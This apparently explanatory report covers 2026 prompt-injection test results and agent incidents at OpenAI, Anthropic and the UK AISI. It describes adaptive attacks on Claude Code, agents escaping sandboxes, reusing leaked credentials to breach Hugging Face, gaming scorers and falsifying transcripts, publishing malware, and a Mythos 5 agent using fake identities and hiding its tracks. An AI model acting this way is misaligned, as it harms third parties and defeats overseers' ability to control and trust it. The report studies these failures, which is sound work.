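In an adaptive attack, the attacker adjusts to the target and its defences. The fall from 2.09% to 0.41% is a substantial improvement between two Claude models, and GPT-6 Sol looks somewhat better than GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI's tests stayed the same. Other pairs of rows are not comparable. Opus 4.6 had a perfect score in coding and the later Opus 4.8 did not, but Opus 4.8 may have faced harder attacks. Opus 4.6's results also differed between coding and operating a screen, so a single figure for a model can mislead a buyer. The invoice agent's maker would want a figure for agents that read email and make payments.

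Later results are consistent with this but include fewer numbers. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5, Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, had the lowest attack success rate yet on an external benchmark from Gray Swan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on the external benchmark for indirect injection. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

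Google's Gemini 4 family also seems hard to hijack. The security company PromptArmor says its benchmark *FrontierBreach*, which uses long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, is the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in that claim. If the claim is right, the model resists the attacks in the usual tests but can still be hijacked.

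### Is the problem becoming small enough?

OpenAI makes a hopeful case that although attackers and defenders are both improving, the developer can run far more practice attacks than any criminal and can train on the results. Human testers are too slow to find every weakness, so the company trained a model to attack other models. *GPT-Red* (2026) presents this automated attacker as a way to find and fix flaws before wider release, and states that OpenAI's latest models already scored near the maximum on the commonly used tests. The attacker learned through self-play, improving by practising against other models. By August, its direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol only about 0.05% of the time. Filters around the model then catch some of the remaining attacks.

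Indirect attacks are the weak point of the three GPT-5.6 models. TechRepublic reports average success rates of 2.94% to 3.77%, dozens of times the rate for direct attacks on Sol. It adds that these are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach. Real attacks could succeed less or more often, since an attacker may be less skilled than GPT-Red or may think of something GPT-Red never tried.

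Sceptics argue that a low score mostly reflects the attacks in the test. Dziemian and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and others, as evidence that adaptive attacks can easily defeat defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. A similar case in August 2026 involved the automatic mode of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in which a safety check replaces most requests for the user's approval. Heaton (2026) reports in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that an outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each without a successful attack. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for this target that succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample.

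Rehberger set up a website so that the agent met obstacles, and its reasonable attempts to get around them led it to run his code. The attack contained no harmful request, so a filter that looks for hostile instructions would have found little to block. It exploited the agent's tendency to improvise when something goes wrong, which was also behind the PocketOS deletion. The commissioned test was still accurate for the 72 scenarios it covered, but neither it nor Rehberger's few trials show how often attacks would succeed in ordinary use.

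The two sides disagree partly because they have different attackers in mind. Training seems to work well against people who copy old attacks, as the failure of the Qwen attacks on Opus 4.5 suggests. The evidence supports the sceptics when a skilled attacker has time to work on one target. In the 2026 contest, successes against every model kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. When Opus 4.6 was operating a computer through its screen, attackers had a better than even chance of succeeding within 200 attempts, even with safeguards.

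Much then depends on how easily an attacker can practise. Contestants saw the agent's response at once, while the fraudster who emails the invoice agent learns only whether the money arrives, and repeated failures might alert the company. But the fraudster could build a similar agent with the same public model, practise on it in private, and send the company only an attack that works. The copy need not be exact, because attacks transfer between models.

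CAISI concludes that security tests must keep changing as attackers do, and Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat their contest with new scenarios and models. They also argue that training alone will not be enough, and that companies should limit what a hijacked agent can do. If the invoice agent's payment tool had accepted only bank accounts the manager had already approved, it would have blocked the €900 transfer to the fraudster even though the model requested it.

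## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test inside sandboxes. They found a way onto the internet, collected login details that people had left exposed there, and used them to get into Hugging Face's live servers. No outsider had hijacked the agents, and nobody had told them to attack the company. The break-in was an unsanctioned action, meaning one outside what the agents' operators intended or authorised. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

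Two long accounts appeared on August 26, 2026. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

### The test and the intended isolation

The software developer Simon Willison dates ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, to a paper of May 11, 2026. In each task, the agent gets a program with a known weakness and must turn that weakness into a working attack. It proves success by retrieving a flag, a piece of secret data that the attack should expose. The instructions told the agents to use only the specified weakness and warned that they would fail if they used any other route.

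OpenAI uses the test to estimate the most a model could do, so it switched off its cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking requests or actions in its released products. About 95% of the agents involved in the break-in ran on a research model that OpenAI says it never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. The research model was about as large as Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

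Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without direct internet access. Some tasks require extra software, so OpenAI let the sandboxes download it from a package server that it hosted itself, running JFrog's Artifactory. The server could reach the internet to fetch packages. It also served many agents at once and was not designed to hide one user's activity from another, so it linked the sandboxes to each other as well as to the internet.

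### Signs from May onwards

Agents had already misused this server in May and June, as OpenAI's chronology shows.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 8 | An agent in training has a task that depends on web links it cannot open. It tries to get online through the package server and fails. |
| May 12 | Another agent in training leaves a note on the server asking for a missing file. |
| May 26 | Agents get online through the server, partly with the help of such notes. Around this time, an internal OpenAI team notices the notes and some forbidden internet access. |
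| June 26 | Agents taking ExploitGym gain administrator access to the server. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the test and advise that they need not stop the run. |
| July 4 to 6 | Heavy use by agents crashes the server. Staff discover the administrator access, rebuild the server, remove the shared login from new work and block the known flaws. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |

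The rebuild happened to erase the agents' notes. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know that the notes existed or why they mattered, although another team had seen some of them in late May. OpenAI conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary that accompanied the technical report, that some early signs should have led to an earlier response. Staff had repaired a compromised server, but when the tests resumed, the agents still had tasks they could not do and a server that all of them could reach.

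### The break-in

On July 8, agents got online again through the rebuilt server, using flaws that OpenAI did not know about. They also started leaving messages again, this time as folder names. That evening, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas, and that post started the main message board. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting there.

On July 9, agents took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud provider, and used it as a base because it had easier internet access. The next day, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Early on July 11, an agent uploaded a specially made dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to reveal some of its credentials. That afternoon, agents began running commands on the company's servers, and in under 13 hours they had administrator-level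 access to several groups of linked machines. By July 13, they had run code on 41 production workers, the servers that process datasets for the live site. They had also downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of other internal data.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used the message board, posting over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6% of the agents used the board. But of the 533 agents that had been active there for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part. Agents mostly found the board while already looking for a way around their task, so the other agents might not have joined at the same rate if they had found it.

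A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on July 12. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13, when the attack was already fading, so nobody knows how far the agents would have got otherwise.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on July 16. The company could tell that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried it out, but not who was running the system. It had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. On July 17, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

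Meanwhile, agents had also attacked OpenAI's own systems. On July 19, they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters and set off the alert that led the company to discover the rest of the agents' activity. A later section examines the delay in discovering it. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model and used keys that the earlier agents had left on the package server. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face about them, and the two companies realised that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. Two days later, members of Congress cited the case in a bill on shutting down AI models, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. JFrog also had to make repairs, and in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), Willison notes that JFrog credited OpenAI in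 its release notes with finding eight flaws.

### Why the agents did it

The incident began with tasks that the agents could not solve. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The other 700 made up the remaining 7%, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

Many tasks in ExploitGym are impossible, though some unsolved ones may only be very hard. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken through the specified weakness. That is more than the 22% that no model had solved, possibly because OpenAI's scorer checked only whether the flag was correct, so models could have passed some impossible tasks in another way.

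OpenAI's training had also rewarded the kind of behaviour that followed, and each reward makes similar behaviour more likely in future. Agents had been rewarded for reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test set-up, copied the original and received full credit. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its tools had no way to set one. It found that its browser had unrestricted control of the machine, used this to change the time, and was rewarded.

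OpenAI looked for such cases in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers. Over one training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed their surroundings more and more often. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this habit came from legitimate training in teamwork. The research model was also in training while the first message board existed, so it may have learned to use such boards directly.

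OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and those that reasoned longer were more likely to probe their sandbox and join the board. Agents also tend to work longest on tasks they cannot solve, and OpenAI's figures do not separate the effect of longer reasoning from the effect of an unsolvable task.

The shared server then let agents combine what had been separate attempts. When one agent found a login, hundreds could use it. Some agents damaged or ended their own runs in experiments that could only help others. Messages could also lead an agent to act despite its reservations. OpenAI describes an agent that had ruled out unauthorised harm to real systems in its reasoning, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. This resembles indirect prompt injection, except that no attacker had planted the message.

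The agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, but none of them alerted one.

The same conditions can arise in ordinary work. The PocketOS agent also met an obstacle, found a credential and used it for something nobody had requested. The invoice agent would face an impossible task if its instructions required a purchase order that somebody had deleted. Several office agents might well share a document store. However, the agents in ExploitGym had already been told to hack and had their filters off, which probably made them more likely to attack a third party.

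### Were they looking for answers or trying to fool the scorer?

In its statement of July 21, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and wrote that they had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. According to the technical report, the agents tried to cheat by finding the solutions online.

Wijk and colleagues found that many agents had little need for solutions, because within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a model would also check their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the specified weakness. Much of the work on the board was therefore about making a cheat look legitimate. Agents searched Hugging Face largely for clues about how the scorer worked.

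To compare the two purposes, the researchers had AI agents label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour with the most new arrivals. The labelling agents marked 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Most were in both groups, so the labelling agents also chose a main purpose for each, which was the scorer in about 60% of cases and solutions or records in about 30%. The researchers did not have time to check the labels closely, and they note that an agent might want records of earlier attempts to study the scorer.

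OpenAI's August summary is closer to this view. In it, the company accepts that the agents often reasoned about how to pass the scorer and that most of them already had the right flag. The remaining difference is mainly in emphasis, but it affects the remedy. If agents are searching for answers, a company can keep the answers out of their reach. That would not help against agents that try to make cheating look like honest work, and such agents make test results weaker evidence for releasing a model.

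OpenAI's version of the test did not include the second check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated, and breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

### Did the agents falsify their transcripts?

The agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, so they put a lot of work into altering them. The two reports measured different things, which is why they seem to disagree about whether the agents succeeded.

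| | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Material | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from agents that used the board between July 7 and 13 | OpenAI's own review of training and test runs |
| Question | Did the transcript show a false command or a false result? | Did tampering change the logs that OpenAI's graders or monitors see? |
| Finding | Yes, in at least 96 transcripts (about 7%), in small tests | Agents tried, but no attempt that OpenAI observed had this effect |

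The agents studied by Wijk and colleagues had found ways to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, or to insert an invented result. The researchers found no agent that had rewritten earlier entries by July 13, although many tried. They found only obvious tests of the technique but warn that more skilful falsification would have been harder to detect. Their search also missed at least one known case, so 7% is a minimum.

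Both findings could be correct if OpenAI means that no agent changed or deleted what its logs had stored. A log can accurately store a false result and still mislead anyone who relies on it. The two reports may also refer to different records. OpenAI did not run its chain-of-thought monitors on this test, and the test's scorer did not read transcripts. OpenAI does not explain how its statement fits with the 96 transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report when they published theirs.

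Both reports found that the agents mainly tried to deceive automated scoring, with little sign that they tried to deceive people. The clearest exceptions involved Hugging Face, where an agent described a malicious change to the company's code as a routine diagnostic. The agents also discussed their cheating openly in their chains of thought, and a search specifically for attempts to disguise this reasoning found no evidence of any. At least in this case, the reasoning was therefore better evidence of what the agents were doing than some of the recorded commands.

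### What the 100-fold reduction shows about released products

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how prone a model is to compromising infrastructure while it takes ExploitGym. OpenAI found that this tendency "can drop over 100x" when the model runs in the harness of a released product, with that product's system prompt (its standing instructions), compared with the simpler, generic prompts that OpenAI uses to test research models. The technical report gives this result for both ChatGPT and Codex, and describes the Codex experiments as preliminary.

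This fits the earlier evidence that the same model can behave very differently in different harnesses. Codex's system prompt, for instance, encourages the model to stay within bounds. Released products also have cyber classifiers, which Wijk and colleagues think would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, although they did not investigate this. These agents' behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how often ChatGPT or Codex would do something similar.

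The result is much weaker evidence about whether those products are safe. OpenAI published a ratio without the starting rate, the number of runs or the name of the model, and the word "can" suggests that the reduction may have been smaller in some conditions. If half the runs had involved an attempt, a 100-fold reduction would leave one run in 200, or 100 agents out of 20,000. In July, a single agent found the logins that hundreds of others later used.

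The invoice agent's maker has no reason to expect the same reduction if it connects an OpenAI model to its own harness and instructions. OpenAI also did not report testing whether the reduction holds against an attacker, whose injected instructions might weaken a system prompt's effect. Internal tests may run without these protections, as this one did, so the result does not show that those tests are safe.

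### The limits of the outside investigation

OpenAI's first statement left many questions unanswered. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, asking the company to share far more so that others could learn from the case. OpenAI partly met such demands by letting in outside researchers, but it controlled much of what they could examine.

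Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. OpenAI limited the scope to June 26 through July 13, and almost all the transcripts they read date from July 7 or later. They did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's handling of the incident. They also could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. Their report is therefore strong evidence of what the agents did in one week, but the public has only OpenAI's account of the causes in training.

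OpenAI was allowed to remove any non-public information from the report. The researchers state that, apart from the removals they disclose, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. They acknowledge that they considered whether the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

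Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. These agents made mistakes that took some time to notice, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. The researchers saw no sign that these agents had lied, but could not rule it out.

The coverage of the final set of transcripts is easier to trust. The researchers picked 100 messages from the board at random and traced 99 of them to an agent in the set. By OpenAI's count, the roughly 285 transcripts they had used on their first two visits contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, and the researchers learned only on the third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying some of their tool calls.

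## Real targets attacked in Anthropic's and the UK institute's tests

OpenAI's disclosure of July 21, 2026 prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had got online during hacking tests. Staff searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), dated July 30, describes them. In August, the company found a fourth incident, from January, among transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic reported in September that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts had found no others as serious.

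All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by the testing company Irregular, in which an agent must break into a practice machine and retrieve a flag. Anthropic stated in the instructions that the agent had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Unlike OpenAI's, these agents therefore did not need to exploit an unknown flaw to get online. The instructions also set no limits on where the agent could look for the flag. Anthropic had switched off its cyber classifiers, as is usual in such tests, but the models still had their ordinary safety training.

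### Four incidents in seven runs

| Model | Runs | What went wrong in the exercise | What the agent did to real systems | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | The agent accidentally made its target unreachable | Gained administrator access to an outsider's machine, collected more credentials and read one person's private information | It used up its token budget |
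| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | The agent could not find the flag, then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded user records and, in the most aggressive run, deleted an account | In that run, the company's server stopped responding |
| Internal research model | 1 | The practice machine shut down automatically after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's system and installed a remote-control script | The agent recognised a real company and stopped |
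| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | A document in the exercise told staff to install a software package that did not exist | Published malicious software under that name, then used a security company's leaked credentials to enter its live database | The session timed out while the agent was preparing another package |

The Mythos 5 run involved the most effort. The agent wanted to publish its package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried to find cryptocurrency and to use payment credentials to buy a number. These attempts failed, but it eventually found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages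 to check them. Anyone else who installed the package before PyPI removed it would have run the same code.

Early in the run, the agent wrote that publishing to the real PyPI would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet around it was simulated, partly because the systems it reached gave the year as 2026.

The Opus 4.6 agent recognised that it had made its task impossible and used a command to end the run, but a fault in Anthropic's harness stopped the command from working. It tried to quit seven more times, and in the meantime attacked a third party. Anthropic later replayed the research model's run with a working way to quit and a promise of no penalty. In every replay, the model abandoned the task within four turns of finding that its target had shut down. A reliable way to quit might therefore have prevented two of the four incidents.

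### From operational failure to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic judged the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (Alignment here means that a model reliably acts as its developers intend, including staying within limits.) The company had told the models that they had no internet access, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat whatever they reached as part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three, a research model, had stopped without prompting. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company did not intend this model for general release.

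A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026), Anthropic still blamed the set-up but also identified two faults in the models. In its September assessment, the company called these biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed when its only evidence was what they had written.

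Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from its run in isolation and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the agent had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions during the run. For the research model, the figures were 66% and 31% over the stretch in which it deliberated about this question. Some of the gap is to be expected, because the agent had been told there was no internet access and the copies had not. A careful reader who trusted that instruction would also have been slower to accept evidence against it.

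The change in Mythos 5's answers is harder to excuse, because the model acknowledged possible effects on real systems less often as the evidence that the internet was real grew. Researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the agent's actions might affect real systems. Just after the agent committed to the malicious package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and to nearly zero when the agent published the package. The model also admitted possible harm more often when the researchers presented the question as a private note that no operator would read (27% of answers, against 13% otherwise).

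### Changing the evidence and running the model again

A chain of thought alone cannot show whether a stated belief led to an action or only accompanied it, so Anthropic tested this by resampling. Researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point, edited what the model had seen or written, and let the model continue from there many times. If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the internet was simulated, evidence that weakened this belief should have made attacks less frequent.

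| Model | Edit | What the researchers counted | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs, such as certificates, that the internet was real | Wrote that the target might be real | About 11% | 88% |
| Mythos 5 | The same signs | Acted outside the sandbox | About 45% | About 45% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was years old | Accessed the company's system | 69% | 67% |
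| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on that system forbidding access | Accessed the company's system | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note forbidding access | Accessed the company's system | 69% | 0% |
| Research model | Replaced the real company's name with an invented one | Stopped within ten actions | 5.5% | 0% |
| Research model | Added a statement to its reasoning that the target was real | Stopped within ten actions | 5.5% | 100% |

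Evidence that the company was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote but had little effect on what it did, so its stated belief was a poor explanation of the attack. Opus 4.7 had mostly accepted that the company was real, so further proof made no difference. Its actions depended on whether it believed it had permission, which it had assumed without checking.

When the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded its package by the original route, though in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. Its statements that a target "might" be real could reflect a very low estimated probability. In one exchange, it put the chance at 5%, then lowered its estimate to 1% or 2% when asked why it was going ahead anyway. Across all such exchanges, it withdrew its admission that the target might be real 56% of the time and stopped or scaled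 back its actions 7% of the time. Even if the 5% estimate was sincere, that is a high risk to take with other people's computers.

Resampling also has weaknesses. The edits may look artificial, a second model often has to make up the tool results, and if a transcript already contains harmful actions, the model may partly be continuing them. Anthropic's researchers place most trust in the chain of thought and in answers to questions, because they have the most experience interpreting them. They also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. In 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the translation contained a signal that the environment was real. The translations can include invented details, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

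The experiments also undermined the most hopeful finding from July. When Anthropic re-ran the research model from the moment it had recognised a real company, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of re-runs. If the chance of stopping was an independent 5.5% for every ten actions, it would be about 43% over 100 actions. If the model's choices were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

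A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of re-runs when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came after it. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which a model carries on with what it has been doing, and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely.

### How often newer models do the same

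Anthropic measured the behaviour from a fresh start in scenarios where another model simulates the agent's surroundings. In the first, the agent gets a hacking exercise that it can solve only by going outside the stated scope. Researchers counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system. In the second, the agent has a programming or data task that it cannot finish without probing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox.

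| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempted sandbox escape in the programming and data tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 improve on Mythos 5, as Anthropic says, but in the hacking exercise both had higher rates than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Progress is clearer on sandbox escapes, where Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, although Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did.

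These percentages do not estimate how often the models misbehave in use, because the model that runs each scenario actively tries to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often real work presents an impossible task with unclear limits. Anthropic also warns against ranking the models closely by these scores. In every run with a severely harmful action, the agent had written, correctly, that at least part of its surroundings was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the rest, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. Bad behaviour would be much less worrying if it occurred only in obvious simulations, but in the original incidents Mythos 5 reached the same conclusion and was wrong.

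A third scenario copied parts of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks open to reward hacking did so in 38% of runs. This supports OpenAI's view that rewarding such shortcuts in training contributed to its own incident.

Anthropic's audits before release had found no sign of misalignment this severe. Earlier system cards had described milder cases, such as Fable 5 talking itself into price-fixing in a business simulation. The company had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being simulated or real and could not be solved within its scope, but it has since added one.

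Anthropic found no single cause in training, but it is now reasonably confident that it made a mistake in choosing which of two versions of Mythos 5 to release. The first was trained on a few early tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, in which something legitimately blocks the work and the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. The second was trained without these tasks. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where higher is worse, the released model averaged about 4.1, compared with 2.8 for a version trained on a broader set of such tasks.

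Nearly all this evidence comes from Anthropic, whose models did the damage, although it has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check its analysis. In September, Anthropic agreed to an investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR's separate and more limited review of October 20, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on Anthropic's own August report. Anthropic had the right to veto its publication but removed nothing.

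### The UK institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident between July 25 and 28, 2026. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on two simulated networks. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The counts are small, and the runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub that later agents found and used.

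AISI's agents misused internet access that the institute had deliberately given them so that they could download tools. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox that separated it from the institute's other systems, so this was not a sandbox escape. In OpenAI's test, by contrast, agents had broken through a barrier, and in Anthropic's, the barrier was missing by mistake. A better-sealed sandbox would have helped in AISI's test only by removing the agents' internet access.

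In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by tampering with software the target uses. According to *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026), the attack began after the agent failed to solve the challenge within the rules. The agent noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, and picked out a project that it thought the machine downloaded. The project's developers had nothing to do with the test.

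The agent proposed a malicious change to the project's code and created several fake identities to pressure a maintainer (one of the people who look after it) into approving the change. It also planted hidden instructions for the developers' AI coding tools. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. By contrast, Anthropic had found no attempt at concealment in its own four incidents.

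The maintainer refused the change. AISI's security staff noticed the agent on July 28, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that only human vigilance prevented it in several cases.

Faulty instructions were only part of the cause. In some runs, they led the agent to believe wrongly that it had to go out of scope to solve the challenge. But agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

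In August, AISI was unsure how far the agent had understood that its targets were real, according to the technical report quoted by Willison. AISI and Anthropic shared findings, then published separate analyses on October 23. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the episode "a serious failure of alignment", according to Constantin.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI used a variant of resampling in which they edited the summary that a harness makes when the history grows too long. They took the summary from just before the malicious code change and added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it continue for up to 50 turns with simulated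 tool results.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm real people and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples. These results look worse than Anthropic's finding that a single plain statement stopped the original upload. Part of the reason may be that Anthropic's statement was in the latest tool result, while AISI's additions were in a summary of earlier work.

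Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared in this way frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The six include OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The result depends somewhat on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. The seventh model, Opus 5.5, never attacked, but its reasoning more often mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment, so it may behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test. The researchers left out GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too readily for its results to be informative.

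### How much carries over to released products

Both organisations caution against applying these results to ordinary use. AISI notes that the models are not sold in the configuration it tested. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

Safeguards are the best argument for this view. Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents on which Anthropic tried them. But according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic offers Mythos 5 without those classifiers to invited organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic was still developing rules for these partners at the end of August. A filter for hacking would also do little to stop an agent from exceeding its authority when using a payment tool.

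Better instructions would probably have prevented some of the harm. Anthropic wrongly told its agents that they had no internet access and set no limits on what they could do, and AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if the agent turns out to have access. Opus 4.7 obeyed a clear prohibition every time. With Mythos 5, the effect of reminders faded, which is a reason not to rely on instructions alone in a task that runs for hours.

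Agents may try to cross security boundaries even during ordinary work. Hacking exercises reward persistence and tell the agent to attack something, unlike most office jobs, but the sandbox-escape scenarios were ordinary programming and data work, and Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of them. Mythos 5.1 did so in none, which suggests that training can greatly reduce this behaviour, at least in simulations.

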